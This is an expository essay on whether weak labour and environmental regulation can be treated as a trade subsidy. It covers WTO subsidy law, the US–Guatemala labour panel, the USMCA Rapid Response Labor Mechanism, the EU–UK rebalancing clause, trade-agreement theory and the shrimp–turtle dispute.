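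The final objection is that each state has the right to choose its own rules. If weak regulation were a subsidy, trade officials in the importing state would have to decide whether another country's factory, labour and pollution laws were good enough. Most governments did not want to give one another that power in the Uruguay Round. The objection is legally sound, because states have consented to limits on subsidies but not to general limits on lax regulation. It does not settle what the law should be, since subsidies are also a domestic choice and governments found it worthwhile to restrict them. It is weakest when the choice harms people across a border, such as those in the town downstream of the untested factory, who had no vote on whether to test it.

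### Attempts to widen the definition

Critics of weak regulation often call it environmental or social dumping. In trade law, a firm dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than its normal value, usually its price at home. If the imports injure a domestic industry, GATT allows an anti-dumping duty to make up the difference. The untested factory is not normally dumping, because it saves 10 dollars on every pump, wherever the pump is sold. If it charges 90 dollars both at home and abroad, there is no price difference for a duty to make up.

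According to the blog post *Environmental Dumping?*, the European Parliament invited the European Commission to examine whether anti-dumping and subsidy rules could take disregard for global social and environmental agreements into account "in some way". A producer's advantage would then count as dumping or an undue subsidy because its state had disregarded a common agreement, not because its laws differed from Europe's. This would partly solve the problem of the baseline, but not that of measurement.

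The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2006 that a firm that emits carbon dioxide without paying for the damage receives a subsidy, just as if it did not have to pay the full cost of its workers. He applied this to the United States, which had stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and urged other countries to tax or keep out American goods made with a lot of energy.

Carbon is a favourable case for such an argument. A tonne does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so the baseline can be the cost of that damage rather than any country's law. The damage is also cross-border harm, unlike the 10-dollar saving on tests. But under the present definition the claim fails for the same reason as the pump maker's, which is that a tax a legislature never passed is not revenue "otherwise due".

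The United States proposed changing the definition in December 2020, near the end of President Trump's first term. The proposal was a draft decision for WTO ministers. *Countervailing Weak Environmental Protections*, a blog post that questions the proposal, reproduces much of the text. The first operative paragraph would make a state's failure to adopt and effectively enforce environmental laws at or above "a threshold of fundamental standards" an actionable subsidy. Under the second, if an industry benefited disproportionately from standards below the threshold, an importing state could charge a countervailing duty equal to the benefit.

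The draft answers some of the objections better than others. Its test of whether an industry benefits disproportionately identifies the cases where exchange rates would not cancel the advantage. Under the draft, the benefit to the firm matters rather than the cost to the government, as the United States had argued in the 1980s. But the operative paragraphs do not specify what the fundamental standards are, who would set them, or how to calculate what a firm has saved. They appear to remove the requirement of a financial contribution by declaring weak protection a subsidy. The draft also leaves unclear whether the decision was meant to override the usual requirements, a question raised in the blog post.

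The post also asks whether other countries would use the rule against the United States. Europeans, for example, might charge duties on American farm products, since American environmental rules are not the strictest in the world and many farming practices could fall within "environmental measures". This exposure is awkward for a proposal whose likely targets, the post suggests, were developing countries. The operative paragraphs also do not require a state to meet the threshold itself before it charges duties on others for missing it. WTO members have not adopted the draft.

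The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Regulations Improving and Strengthening the Enforcement of Trade Remedies Through the Administration* (2024) took a smaller, unilateral step in the same direction. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, the department proposed the changes in May 2023, received more than 50 comments, and set them to take effect on 24 April 2024.

Part of the rule concerns anti-dumping cases in which a "particular market situation" distorts costs or prices in the exporting country. Investigators who find such a situation may set aside a producer's recorded costs and use other figures. According to the law-firm note *Commerce Department Issues Final Regulations to Enhance and Strengthen Trade Law Enforcement*, the department wrote the provision partly in response to court decisions that had limited its power to make these findings. The department may now consider weak labour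 and environmental protections, among other circumstances.

In the pump example, American investigators might find that the lack of testing had distorted costs. They could add the missing 10 dollars to get a normal value of 100 dollars. The factory sells its pumps in the United States for 90 dollars, so the duty would be 10 dollars. The domestic pump maker could not get this duty under subsidy law.

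A United States duty that counts the cost of tests a factory never ran might not survive a challenge at the WTO. Argentina's tax on soybean exports kept soybeans cheap at home, so the European Union replaced Argentine biodiesel producers' actual soybean costs with higher ones when it calculated anti-dumping duties. The Appellate Body ruled against the European Union in 2016, holding that a producer's records need only reflect what the producer actually spent. By that standard, the records of a factory that runs no tests are accurate if they show no spending on tests. The Appellate Body is no longer functioning, however, so the United States could block a ruling against it by appealing.

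The rule's provision on unpaid fines has a firmer basis in the agreement, which expressly counts government revenue that is due but "not collected". It is also less novel, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Regulations Update Scope/Circumvention Procedures, Clarify CVD Practice* describes it as codifying an existing practice. The department may treat an uncollected fee, fine or penalty as revenue forgone, whether or not the foreign government tried to collect it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's later rule, *Regulations Enhancing the Administration of the Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Trade Remedy*, amended the same regulations in December 2024, including on the cash deposits importers pay.

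An unpaid fine is a poor measure of weak enforcement, though. Suppose the lax state does have a testing law, with a fine of 2,000 dollars for each year a factory skips the tests, but never collects it. A factory that makes 1,000 pumps a year saves 10,000 dollars, or 10 dollars a pump, by not testing. The uncollected fine is only 2 dollars a pump, so the duty can be at most 2 dollars, which leaves the domestic firm at an 8 dollar disadvantage. The department would also have to show that the favour was specific, which is difficult if the state fines no one. And the lax state can escape the duty by repealing its testing law, because then there is no fine to collect.

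## Failure to enforce labour law: the United States against Guatemala

Subsidy law does little for the domestic pump maker when a foreign government lets factories ignore its testing law. Governments have tried to address part of this problem in separate trade agreements, in which each promises to enforce its own labour law, which then serves as the baseline. The United States first took such a complaint to dispute settlement against Guatemala, and lost in 2017.

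In *Free Trade, Fair Trade, and Selective Enforcement*, Meyer traces the promise to enforce labour laws back to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of the early 1990s. Critics feared that firms would move to Mexico, where employers often broke labour laws that looked adequate on paper, and that other governments would lower their standards to keep jobs. President Clinton therefore negotiated side agreements that required the United States, Mexico and Canada to enforce their labour and environmental laws.

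### The promise and the complaint

The agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic contains a similar promise. To prove a breach, a complainant must show that a state failed to enforce its labour laws effectively, through a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and "in a manner affecting ...". The accused state can still defend itself by showing that it used its discretion reasonably or made a genuine decision to spend its resources elsewhere.

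According to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, the ruling came nine years after unions first complained to the US government. The United States asked for a panel in August 2011, but the two governments then negotiated an enforcement plan and signed it in April 2013. The United States revived the case in September 2014, after Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of the plan.

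The United States' main claim concerned employers who had dismissed workers for trying to form a union or bargain collectively. Guatemalan courts had ordered the employers to take the workers back but had not enforced the orders. The United States also claimed that labour inspectors did their work badly or did not penalise the violations they found.

### Failures at eight worksites

The panel in *In the Matter of Guatemala* (Banks, Posner and Ramírez Hernández 2017) decided that effective enforcement must be good enough that employers generally comply and can reasonably expect other employers to comply too, but it need not catch every offender. By that standard, the panel found failures affecting 74 workers at eight worksites. Four were run by shipping companies that loaded and unloaded vessels at the port of Quetzal, three by garment manufacturers, and one was a rubber plantation.

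Guatemalan law requires a judge to order reinstatement within 24 hours of a worker's complaint, appoint a court employee to carry out the order, and increase the penalty if the employer disobeys. But workers at one of the shipping companies went six years without reinstatement.

The United States did worse on its claim about inspections, mainly because most of the events it cited took place after it had asked for the panel. The panel found only one failure that predated the request, when the authorities took no action against Fribo, a garment manufacturer that had obstructed inspections in September 2007.

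The United States next had to show that the failures formed a course of conduct. The panel rejected Guatemala's argument that this required a deliberate policy, and asked whether the failures were similar enough, and close enough in time or place, to be connected. If inspectors receive 20,000 complaints a year and respond late to 30 of them, for example, the 30 may be isolated mistakes. The Guatemalan courts had repeatedly broken the same clear rules, which suggested a connection, but eight worksites in five years seemed few. The panel called this a close question and assumed, without deciding, that the United States was right, because the claim failed anyway on the effect on trade.

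### The trade-effect test

The two governments disagreed about what "affecting trade" meant. Guatemala argued that the phrase required proof that its failures had changed the prices or quantities of traded goods. The United States argued that a failure only had to change the conditions of competition, and that any failure that lowered an exporter's labour costs would do so.

The panel rejected both readings and held that a failure affects trade if it gives some competitive advantage to an employer that trades between the parties. Guatemala's test would often be impossible to meet, because an employer may keep its savings from lax enforcement as profit, or a change in the exchange rate may hide their effect on prices. But if any failure at an exporting firm were enough, the words "affecting trade" would mean little more than "related to trade". Under the panel's test, the complainant need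 not calculate the advantage, and a panel may infer it from the circumstances.

Only one of the eight cases met this test. In November 2006 Avandia, a garment manufacturer that exported to the region, dismissed the nine workers who made up the entire provisional committee of a new union, after they tried to start collective bargaining. A court ordered Avandia to take them back, but nine months later the company had reinstated only two, in lesser jobs. The panel had no direct evidence of how this affected the other workers, but could not see how the union drive could have survived. It concluded that Avandia had gained an advantage because it no longer faced much risk of having to bargain with a union.

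The evidence about the other two garment manufacturers was weaker. Fribo had reinstated its 15 workers after about three months, and the United States could prove only one dismissal at Alianza. For the rubber plantation, the only evidence of exports was one worker's statement.

The shipping companies did not compete with foreign ports, so the United States had to show that the companies had passed their savings on to Guatemalan exporters. It had no evidence of the fees they charged, or of how much shipping services contributed to exporters' costs. The companies worked under contract to a quasi-governmental port operator and may have kept any savings for themselves.

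The claim therefore failed. Avandia's case affected trade, but a single case was not a recurring course of conduct. The eight cases together might have been such a course, but the United States had not shown that together they affected trade.

The test turns a complaint about a state's standards into a complaint about competitive harm. The Guatemalan workers had lost their jobs for organising, and the courts had failed to protect them, whether or not their employers exported anything. The United States itself accepted that the promise did not cover government employees whose work does not enter trade. If a similar treaty covered factory safety, the importing state could complain about an untested pump factory that exports, but not about a factory that sold only at home and faced no competition from imports, however dangerous it was to the town downstream.

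Competitive harm is also harder to prove when enforcement is lax for every firm. A panel can compare the costs of one factory that skips its tests with those of domestic rivals that comply, but if no factory tests, the complainant has to estimate what enforcement would have cost them all. The United States argued that impunity at one firm would encourage others in the same industry to break the law. The panel accepted that frequent, well-known failures could have this effect, but it saw no evidence that other employers had heard of these cases. It also had no power to make firms disclose their costs.

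A complaint about general laxity could still succeed after this ruling. United Nations bodies and the International Labour Organization, which sets international labour standards, had reported widespread violations in Guatemala. The United States cited these reports only to support its allegations about particular workplaces, and Banks and colleagues did not decide whether the reports could have proved a system-wide failure. A complaint based on surveys of employers and industry costs might have done better.

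### Who decides which failures to pursue

Meyer presents evidence from energy and fisheries that states enforce trade law selectively, in ways that harm the environment. He thinks governments have wrongly concentrated instead on states that enforce labour and environmental laws selectively to gain a trade advantage. Governments gave fossil fuels about 934 billion dollars of support in 2014 and renewable energy 135 billion. Yet between 2008 and 2018 they brought more than 20 trade investigations and WTO challenges against support for renewable energy, while no WTO member had ever directly challenged another's support for its fossil fuel industry.

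Meyer explains how this pattern distorts competition. A renewable energy producer may have to pay lawyers, lose its government support or face higher duties, and investors may then demand a higher return. Fossil fuel producers avoid these costs, so selective enforcement implicitly subsidises them. Meyer leaves the question of why governments choose these targets to other research.

Meyer also discusses the concern that trade rules bind weak states more tightly than powerful ones. The studies he cites disagree about this. Antigua won a case against the United States over online gambling in 2005, but it had so little trade to restrict in retaliation that the United States had still not complied when he wrote. The labour promise in the Central American agreement also binds the United States, but Guatemala would have had similar trouble enforcing it.

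### A faster procedure against single factories

In 2020 the United States, Mexico and Canada replaced NAFTA with the USMCA, which made labour complaints easier to win. A violation still requires a sustained or recurring failure to enforce labour law that affects trade. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), a panel now presumes that such a failure affects trade or investment unless the accused state proves otherwise.

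This could have changed the result in the Guatemala case, which failed for lack of evidence about trade. Guatemala would have had to show that firing organisers and leaving wages unpaid gave its exporters no advantage, and it had offered little evidence. But the panel would then have had to decide whether the eight cases formed a course of conduct, and the United States might have lost on that point.

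The new agreement also requires each state to maintain basic labour rights in its law, along with acceptable rules on minimum wages, hours and workplace safety. A state can no longer fully satisfy its duties by enforcing a weak law. (The agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom goes further in another direction, with a right to respond when standards diverge.)

Members of Congress doubted that disputes between governments would be enough, so the negotiators added a Rapid Response Labor Mechanism for individual factories and other worksites. It covers only the rights to organise and to bargain collectively. The worksite must be in a priority sector, which includes manufacturing, services and mining but not agriculture. It must also produce goods or services that cross the border or compete with the other country's. This test is close to the reading of "affecting trade" that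 the United States had failed to establish against Guatemala. A government using the mechanism does not have to prove a pattern of failures or a competitive advantage.

A recent case shows how the procedure begins. On 10 September 2026 a Mexican union complained to the US government about Carolina Performance Fabrics, which makes car textiles in Guanajuato. American officials found the evidence credible and asked Mexico on 13 October to investigate. Mexico had 10 days to agree and 45 days to finish. The United States also suspended the final customs assessment of the factory's goods. IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* notes that the suspension does not stop the imports and that the request is not a finding that the company broke the rules.

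If Mexico finds a violation, the governments usually agree on a plan to correct it. If they cannot settle the matter, a panel of labour experts may investigate. The United States may eventually impose tariffs or other penalties on the factory's goods, or block them in cases such as when the owner is a repeat offender.

### The terms for American factories

Mexico can bring a case against an American facility only if the facility is under an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that protects private-sector workers' right to organise. The United States can challenge any covered Mexican facility, even if no Mexican authority has ruled against it. Canada and Mexico have a separate mechanism on similar terms, but Canada and the United States have none.

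The condition makes the mechanism largely useless as a check on American enforcement. If an American factory dismisses union organisers and the Board does nothing, Mexico cannot use the mechanism, even though this is the clearest kind of failure to enforce. Some members of Congress called such conditions "important safeguards" in 2019. Mexico has never brought a case. In El Economista's *México ha estado más veces en el banquillo de los acusados* (2026), a union official said that Mexico could not use the mechanism against the United States at all, which overstates the law but is nearly true in practice.

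The difference has some justification, since Mexico's wages were much lower, many of its unions served employers more than workers, and it had promised specific labour reforms in an annex to the agreement. But these facts explain why most cases would concern Mexico, not why the rules should differ. If American factories respect the right to organise, identical rules would burden them little.

The factory mechanism therefore fails the test of equal exposure. The slower procedure between governments comes much closer, since all three states have the same core duties and face the same presumption. Neither procedure requires the complaining state to comply with the standard itself, so the United States can act against a Mexican factory without first showing that its own factories meet it.

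### Cases to 2026 and the joint review

ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker kept by a trade compliance association, counts at least 50 American cases by 13 October 2026, about half of them against factories in the car industry. The Congressional Research Service counts about 40. Every case, including those Canada brought, concerned a facility in Mexico.

Most cases end without a panel ruling. Panels had ruled in three cases. They found a denial of rights at the Atento Servicios call centre in 2025 and at the Camino Rojo mine in 2026, while the panel in the San Martín mine case decided that it had no jurisdiction. A typical case takes about 75 days from the union's petition, compared with nine years for the Guatemala case. However, three cases in which the United States requested panels in December 2024 still had no published result.

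The mechanism has clearly helped some workers. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* identifies ten cases in which workers formed independent unions and then won substantially better wages. At Alimentos Grole, a food company in Sonora, nine dismissed workers got their jobs back with full back pay.

There is less evidence of a wider effect. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, an American union, says in the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* that the mechanism has helped in some places but has not significantly changed conditions for Mexican workers as a whole. One would expect this, because the procedure deals with one factory at a time. That avoids the difficulty of proving laxity across the economy, but leaves most of the laxity in place.

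Competitive harm remains part of the motive. When the United States announced a case against a Yokohama tire factory in Mexico in September 2026, it mentioned that the company had recently closed a plant in Virginia and laid off nearly 600 workers. Those layoffs are irrelevant to whether the Mexican factory violated its workers' rights.

The first joint review of the agreement, in July 2026, did not change any of these rules. The United States refused to renew the agreement for another 16 years, so it will expire in 2036 unless the three governments renew it. They must review it every year until then. According to Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR*, Mexico's car industry association had asked for the right to file complaints in the United States and Canada. Some labour groups also want the mechanism to apply equally to American and Canadian facilities. The US Trade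 Representative, Jamieson Greer, told a Senate committee that labour standards would probably need more work in 2027. As of 19 October, ICPA had found no published proposal to amend the labour rules. Meanwhile, the United States had put separate tariffs on Mexico, Canada and 58 other economies over forced labour.

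## A right to respond when standards diverge: the EU–UK agreement

Under the labour promises that the United States negotiated with its neighbours, a state can complain only if another has broken a promise. The European Union wanted more than this when the United Kingdom left. British producers would still be selling into the EU market, and EU governments feared that the United Kingdom would cut its labour and environmental standards so that they could undercut EU producers. In the Trade and Cooperation Agreement of December 2020, each side therefore promised not to weaken its standards. The agreement also includes a mechanism called rebalancing, which lets either side respond when their rules grow too far apart, even if neither has broken a promise.

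### The promise not to weaken standards

Articles 387 and 391 forbid each side from reducing its labour, social, environmental or climate protection below the level at the end of 2020 "in a manner affecting trade or investment". Failing to enforce the law counts as reducing protection. The baseline is each side's own past law, so a state that did not require factory tests in 2020 would not have to introduce them.

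The trade test repeats the words on which the United States lost its case against Guatemala, and a new panel would probably consult that ruling, though it would not have to follow it. But the complainant no longer has to prove a sustained or recurring failure. In *Protecting Workers' Rights using the EU UK TCA*, a study for Britain's Trades Union Congress, Ortino (2022) argues that a single breach can be enough if the complainant proves an effect on trade or investment.

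If consultations fail, a panel of experts hears the complaint. The Cabinet Office (2026), the British government department that handles relations with the EU, says the panel arbitrates disagreements over whether one side's standards are regressing. The losing side may choose how to comply and need not adopt the panel's recommendations. If it does nothing, the complainant may eventually suspend trade obligations up to the value of its losses.

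The nearest thing to a test case involved a 2023 British law that allowed employers in services such as health, education and transport to require some staff to work during a strike. The EU said it doubted that the law was compatible with Article 387. The United Kingdom replied that the law did not affect trade or investment. This argument was probably strong, because services such as fire brigades have few foreign competitors. The United Kingdom has since repealed the law.

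### The rebalancing clause

Article 411 recognises each side's right to set its own policies on labour, the environment, climate and subsidies. It allows "appropriate rebalancing measures" if significant divergences in these areas are materially affecting trade or investment. The agreement doesn't specify the form of these measures, but a tariff is the most likely, since the agreement otherwise removes tariffs on goods that originate in either territory.

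The text, which *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* (2020) reproduces, sets several limits:

- The measures may go no further, and last no longer, than is "strictly necessary and proportionate" to remedy the situation.
- The responding side must give priority to measures that disturb the agreement least.
- It must rely on "reliable evidence", and "conjecture or remote possibility" is not enough.

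WTO rules use similar language for cases in which imports threaten to injure an industry. This suggests that a government could act on well-supported forecasts. However, the clause also requires the impacts to be "arising", which could mean that the damage must have begun.

Suppose the United Kingdom repeals a law requiring factory tests, and on 1 March the EU gives notice of a duty on British pumps. The two sides have 14 days to consult, until 15 March. The United Kingdom then has five days to request an arbitration tribunal. If it doesn't, the EU may charge the duty from 20 March, though the United Kingdom can still start an urgent arbitration afterwards.

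If the United Kingdom does request a tribunal, the EU would have to wait before imposing the duty. A tribunal established on 10 April would have 30 days to rule, until 10 May. If it missed that deadline, the EU could impose the duty from 13 May. The United Kingdom could then, after giving notice and consulting, respond with proportionate restrictions of its own, which the agreement calls countermeasures even though no tribunal has authorised them. It would have to lift them within five days of the tribunal's ruling. If the tribunal ruled against the duty, the EU would have three days to say how it would comply.

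The EU could act within eleven weeks, whereas Canada waited four and a half years for permission to respond to Brazil's aircraft subsidies. The procedure is also stricter than the one for countervailing duties, which an importing state can impose before any outside body has reviewed them. According to the blog post, the clause is a potentially powerful new trade remedy, but the advance review will probably limit its use, since a government would need something like an anti-dumping investigation to produce evidence that would satisfy a tribunal.

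Neither side may invoke WTO law to stop the other from rebalancing, but other countries keep their WTO rights. In the post's example, an American company sends parts to a factory it owns in Germany, and the United Kingdom puts a rebalancing duty on the factory's products. The United States might then have a complaint against the United Kingdom.

A rebalancing measure could also threaten the whole trade deal. If either side uses such measures often, or keeps one in place for 12 months, the other can ask for a review of the agreement's trade provisions. If they cannot agree on amendments within a year, either may terminate those provisions. The agreement's ordinary dispute procedure does not cover most of this review process (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The arrangement resembles conditional compliance, because each side may change its standards but could lose some access to the other's market if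 it does.

### Who bears the risk of divergence

The clause partly avoids the baseline problem that makes it hard to treat weak regulation as a subsidy. The United Kingdom applied EU rules until the end of 2020, so the two sides started with nearly the same law and can measure how far their rules have since diverged. Such a clause would be much harder to apply between countries that had always regulated differently.

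Standards can also diverge because one state raises its own. If the EU introduced a new test costing 10 dollars a pump and the United Kingdom kept its old rules, the EU could argue for a duty on British pumps, even though those rules were good enough when the United Kingdom signed the agreement. This is a serious objection to the clause, because one side could make the other choose between copying its new laws and losing trade. The divergence must be significant and its impact material, which reduces this danger but does not remove it.

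The rebalancing clause satisfies equal exposure, since either side can use it on the same terms. It lacks the one-sided conditions that protect American factories under the USMCA. But a duty of the same rate would generally hurt the United Kingdom more, because it sends a larger share of its exports to the other side. According to the Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on UK/EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement Governance Document* (2026), 41 per cent of British exports of goods and services went to the EU in 2025. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the United Kingdom's share of the EU's goods exports as 13.1 per cent.

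### Use and revision to late 2026

As of November 2026, neither side appears to have used the rebalancing clause or brought a formal case about weakened standards. The Commission's report on 2025 describes only one arbitration, about a British ban on fishing for sandeels, a small fish. The Commission did not propose a list of experts for the panels on labour and environmental standards until February 2026, five years after the agreement took effect.

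The right to respond may have gone unused because the threat of a response discouraged both governments from lowering their standards, or because they never wanted to lower them much. We can't tell which from the record, since the right would have gone unused in either case.

The two sides have not announced any change to the clause. In February 2026 they concluded that the agreement was working broadly as expected, and that they had largely carried out its scheduled review through commitments made at a 2025 summit. They reached further deals at a second summit in November 2026, but had not yet published the treaty texts when *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations* (Peers, 2026) summarised the results.

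Those deals reduce divergence directly. The Irish Times' *What’s in the EU-UK reset deal?* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom will follow EU food rules, and in return most animal and plant products will no longer need certificates or border checks from March 2028. British experts will help shape new food laws but will not vote on them. The two sides also plan to link their carbon markets from 2028 if they reach a separate deal on university tuition fees. At the time of the summit, British carbon allowances cost 10 euros less than EU ones, the sort of difference that might otherwise have led to a rebalancing claim.

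### Standards as part of a tariff bargain

Rebalancing assumes that a change in one state's rules can upset a trade bargain without breaking its terms. In papers published from 1999, the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger developed a theory that helps show when this happens. *Fair Trade Agreements* (Passarelli and Staiger, 2024), a preliminary paper, reviews the theory before extending it.

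The theory starts from the fact that a large country can make foreigners pay part of its tariffs. Suppose it puts a 10-dollar tariff on pumps that cost 100 dollars. Foreign makers may cut their price to 96 dollars to keep some of their customers, so buyers pay 106 dollars. The government collects 10 dollars a pump, of which the foreign makers have in effect paid 4. Because the government ignores their loss, it sets the tariff higher than it would if its own citizens bore the whole cost. Other governments do the same, and they all end up with too little trade. A trade agreement lets them cut tariffs together, each giving the others more access to its market in exchange for more access to theirs.

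Access here means the quantity that a country will import at a given world price. A domestic rule can change that quantity just as a tariff can. Hoekman and Nelson point out that a government can see that world prices have changed, and the harm this does, without knowing that a foreign tariff is the cause. Foreign pump makers lose the same sales whether the importing country has raised its tariff or helped its own producers by relaxing a rule.

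Suppose a state has promised to charge a tariff of no more than 5 dollars on each imported pump, and charges exactly that. Foreign makers receive 95 dollars per pump, so pumps sell for 100 dollars there. At that price, the state's buyers want 300 pumps a year and get 200 from domestic factories and 100 from foreign ones.

The state then stops requiring its own factories to run safety tests. Their costs fall, so they make 220 pumps at the same price, and imports fall to 80. The state has kept its promise on tariffs, but its trading partner has lost sales of 20 pumps that it had gained in exchange for its own tariff cuts. Under the theory, the partner may ask the state to restore those sales.

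The state could restore the 20 lost imports by cutting the tariff. If each dollar off the tariff leads buyers to buy 2 more pumps and domestic factories to make 3 fewer, imports rise by 5. Cutting the tariff from 5 dollars to 1 dollar therefore restores all 20. Buyers now want 308 pumps and domestic factories make 208, which leaves 100 for foreign makers. The state could instead give the partner equally valuable access for another product, or bring back the safety tests. If it does none of these, the partner may withdraw access of equal value.

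The partner is not entitled to the safety tests. If the state cuts its tariff to 1 dollar, it has fully met its obligation, even though its factories are as dangerous as before. This is a strength of the theory for anyone who wants states to choose their own rules, but a weakness for anyone who wants to protect the workers. Governments need to agree only on how much trade a change in standards has displaced, not on what the proper standard is.

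The same reasoning applies if the state makes its safety tests stricter. Its factories would produce less, and imports would rise above 100. Under the theory, the state could then raise its tariff enough to bring imports back to 100. Under GATT, however, its tariff ceiling stays at 5 dollars unless it renegotiates. A government may therefore hesitate to improve its standards for fear that its factories will lose sales to imports.

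### Laxity in an exporting industry

The 20-unit claim arises because the lax state's producers compete with imports at home. Most complaints about weak standards instead concern the lax state's exports, and under the theory, the importing state has no claim over those.

In the original pump example, skipping the tests lets the foreign factory sell more pumps at a lower price, so the lax state gets less for each one. At 100 dollars a pump, it could pay for a 900-dollar machine by exporting 9 pumps, but at 90 dollars it needs to export 10. The lax state has not reduced the access it promised to its own market, and the importing state as a whole gains from the lower price.

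The theory treats the domestic pump maker's loss as a problem of how to divide a national gain. The importing state's government can compensate the firm or help its workers find other jobs. If it wants more protection than its tariff ceiling allows, it can renegotiate the ceiling and offer something in return. The importing state is not owed this protection, because the lax state has not withdrawn any concession.

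The conclusion applies only to competitive harm, because cheaper pumps do not compensate the town downstream of an untested factory. It also applies less well when two exporters compete in a third country, as Canada and Brazil did over aircraft, because lax standards in one can lower the price the other gets for its exports.

Like lax standards in exporting industries, export subsidies enlarge trade and make imports cheaper, yet governments have banned them. Passarelli and Staiger acknowledge that the theory has trouble explaining such limits. The reason it offers for trade law to tolerate lax standards would seem to require tolerating export subsidies too.

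The rebalancing clause also departs from the theory by protecting producers from competitive harm that, under the theory, is not a loss to the EU as a whole. If the United Kingdom relaxed a rule and its pump exports rose, the EU could claim a material impact on its trade, even though EU buyers would be getting cheaper pumps.

### When citizens care about fairness

In the theory so far, people care only about material gains and losses. Passarelli and Staiger add a sense of grievance. In their model, citizens decide for themselves what they are owed and feel wronged when trade leaves them with less. Their government takes this into account, either because it cares how they feel or because it fears unrest. The effect on trade agreements depends on what people find unfair.

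Some people may object to the result of trade, whatever caused it. They may think it unfair that they earn less than their parents did, or that another country gets most of the gains. Bagwell and Staiger's conclusions still hold in this case, as long as people have no moral views about their own government's tariffs. Foreign policies still affect these citizens through prices and trade flows, so governments can address the grievance by bargaining over market access, without interfering in each other's standards.

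Citizens' moral views about their own government's tariffs change the purpose of a trade agreement. If citizens believe in free trade on principle, for example, governments might even need an agreement that reduces trade. Passarelli and Staiger suggest that such views could help explain why governments limit export subsidies.

The most important change comes when people object to the foreign government's policy itself. If citizens of the importing state think it wrong for another government to let factories endanger their workers, neither a lower pump price nor a tariff adjustment that returns 20 units of trade removes the objection. The policy now harms them in a way that does not pass through prices. Passarelli and Staiger conclude that governments would then have to negotiate directly about each other's domestic rules, which the WTO's present design does not equip them to do well.

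This is a good reason to negotiate about standards, but it does not give the importing state a right to punish a country that has not agreed to any. The model takes people's feelings as given, whether or not they are justified, and citizens of the lax state may resent foreign interference just as strongly. Even in the model, citizens have claims only on their own government.

Passarelli and Staiger leave justification to philosophers and describe several positions that Mathias Risse has set out. On the strictest view of sovereignty, countries owe each other nothing over their production standards unless production involves atrocities such as slavery or causes material harm across a border. A more moderate view also gives citizens a claim on their own government for protection if trade harms them because foreign social standards conflict with their own. The town downstream would have a case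 on either view, but the domestic pump maker would have one only on the moderate view.

Finding out which kind of unfairness people object to requires evidence. Passarelli and Staiger cite a 2022 study by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, which found that people want more protection from imports when the trading partner is a developing country. This may be because people think such countries' policies are less fair, but the finding does not establish that. Passarelli and Staiger propose survey questions that would separate objections to foreign policies from objections to the losses themselves, but they have not yet asked them.

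## Import conditions on how goods are made: shrimp and carbon

The labour promises in the American trade agreements and the rebalancing clause bind only the governments that signed them. If a government objects to how goods are made in a country that has made no such promise, it usually has to rely on the general exceptions in Article XX of GATT. In 1991 and 1994, GATT panels ruled against American bans on tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins. The first panel held that the exceptions for animal life and natural resources did not cover dolphins outside the importing state's jurisdiction. GATT's members never adopted either report, but the rulings angered environmentalists and seemed to rule out any import condition based on how a product was made.

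Kennedy (1998), in *The Illegality of Unilateral Trade Measures to Resolve Trade-Environment Disputes*, defended much the same conclusion, arguing that negotiation was the only legitimate response because WTO members had accepted a shared framework for such disputes. In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body took a less strict view in a dispute about shrimp.

### Shrimp nets and sea turtles

Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles in their nets. The United States therefore made its own trawlers use a turtle excluder device, a grid inside the net that lets shrimp through but guides turtles to an opening. Under a 1989 law, Section 609, it also banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles unless it had certified the exporting country. A country whose fishing posed no threat to turtles qualified automatically. Others needed a programme comparable to the American one, which in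 practice meant a law requiring the same device.

This is jurisdictional certification, the approval of a state's whole regulatory system rather than of a firm or product. By the time of the dispute, even fishermen who used the approved device could not sell their catch to the United States unless their government had been certified.

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained in October 1996. The WTO panel held that a state could not use the Article XX exceptions at all if it made access to its market depend on other states' policies. The Appellate Body reversed this in 1998. It said that such conditions are to some degree a common feature of the measures Article XX covers, and that the exceptions would be of little use if the conditions disqualified a measure from the start.

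The Appellate Body then examined whether the ban fell within the exception for exhaustible natural resources. It held that living species can be exhaustible, and noted that a treaty on trade in endangered species lists all seven species of sea turtle among those most at risk. It found a sufficient connection with the United States because the turtles migrate and every species in the case occurs in American waters. It therefore did not decide whether the exception has a territorial limit.

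The United States also met the exception's requirement of matching restrictions at home, because its own trawlers had to use the device.

A ban on pumps from untested factories would be harder to defend. The importing state would probably have to show that the ban was "necessary" to protect human life or health, which would be difficult because the workers in danger never enter its territory. Its case would be stronger if the ban protected its own citizens in the town downstream.

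### The four tests

The ban had a permissible aim, but it also had to satisfy the opening paragraph of Article XX, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. The Appellate Body found that the United States had failed to do so in several ways. The United States kept the law but issued revised guidelines in 1999. Malaysia challenged the new version in October 2000 because it thought that any ban was still unlawful without an international agreement. It lost before a panel and again before the Appellate Body in October 2001 (Pruzin 2001).

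**Comparable effectiveness.** The original US guidelines required other countries to adopt essentially the same turtle protection programme as the United States, whatever the conditions in their waters. The WTO's Appellate Body said that treating countries in different situations alike can be discriminatory, as can treating similar countries differently. Under the revised guidelines, a country could qualify with a different programme if it proved that this protected turtles about as well. Officials also admitted individual shipments from uncertified countries if the trawlers had used turtle excluder devices. Malaysia objected that the guidelines did not address its particular conditions. The Appellate Body answered that they had to be flexible enough to take those conditions into account, but did not need a separate provision for every exporter.

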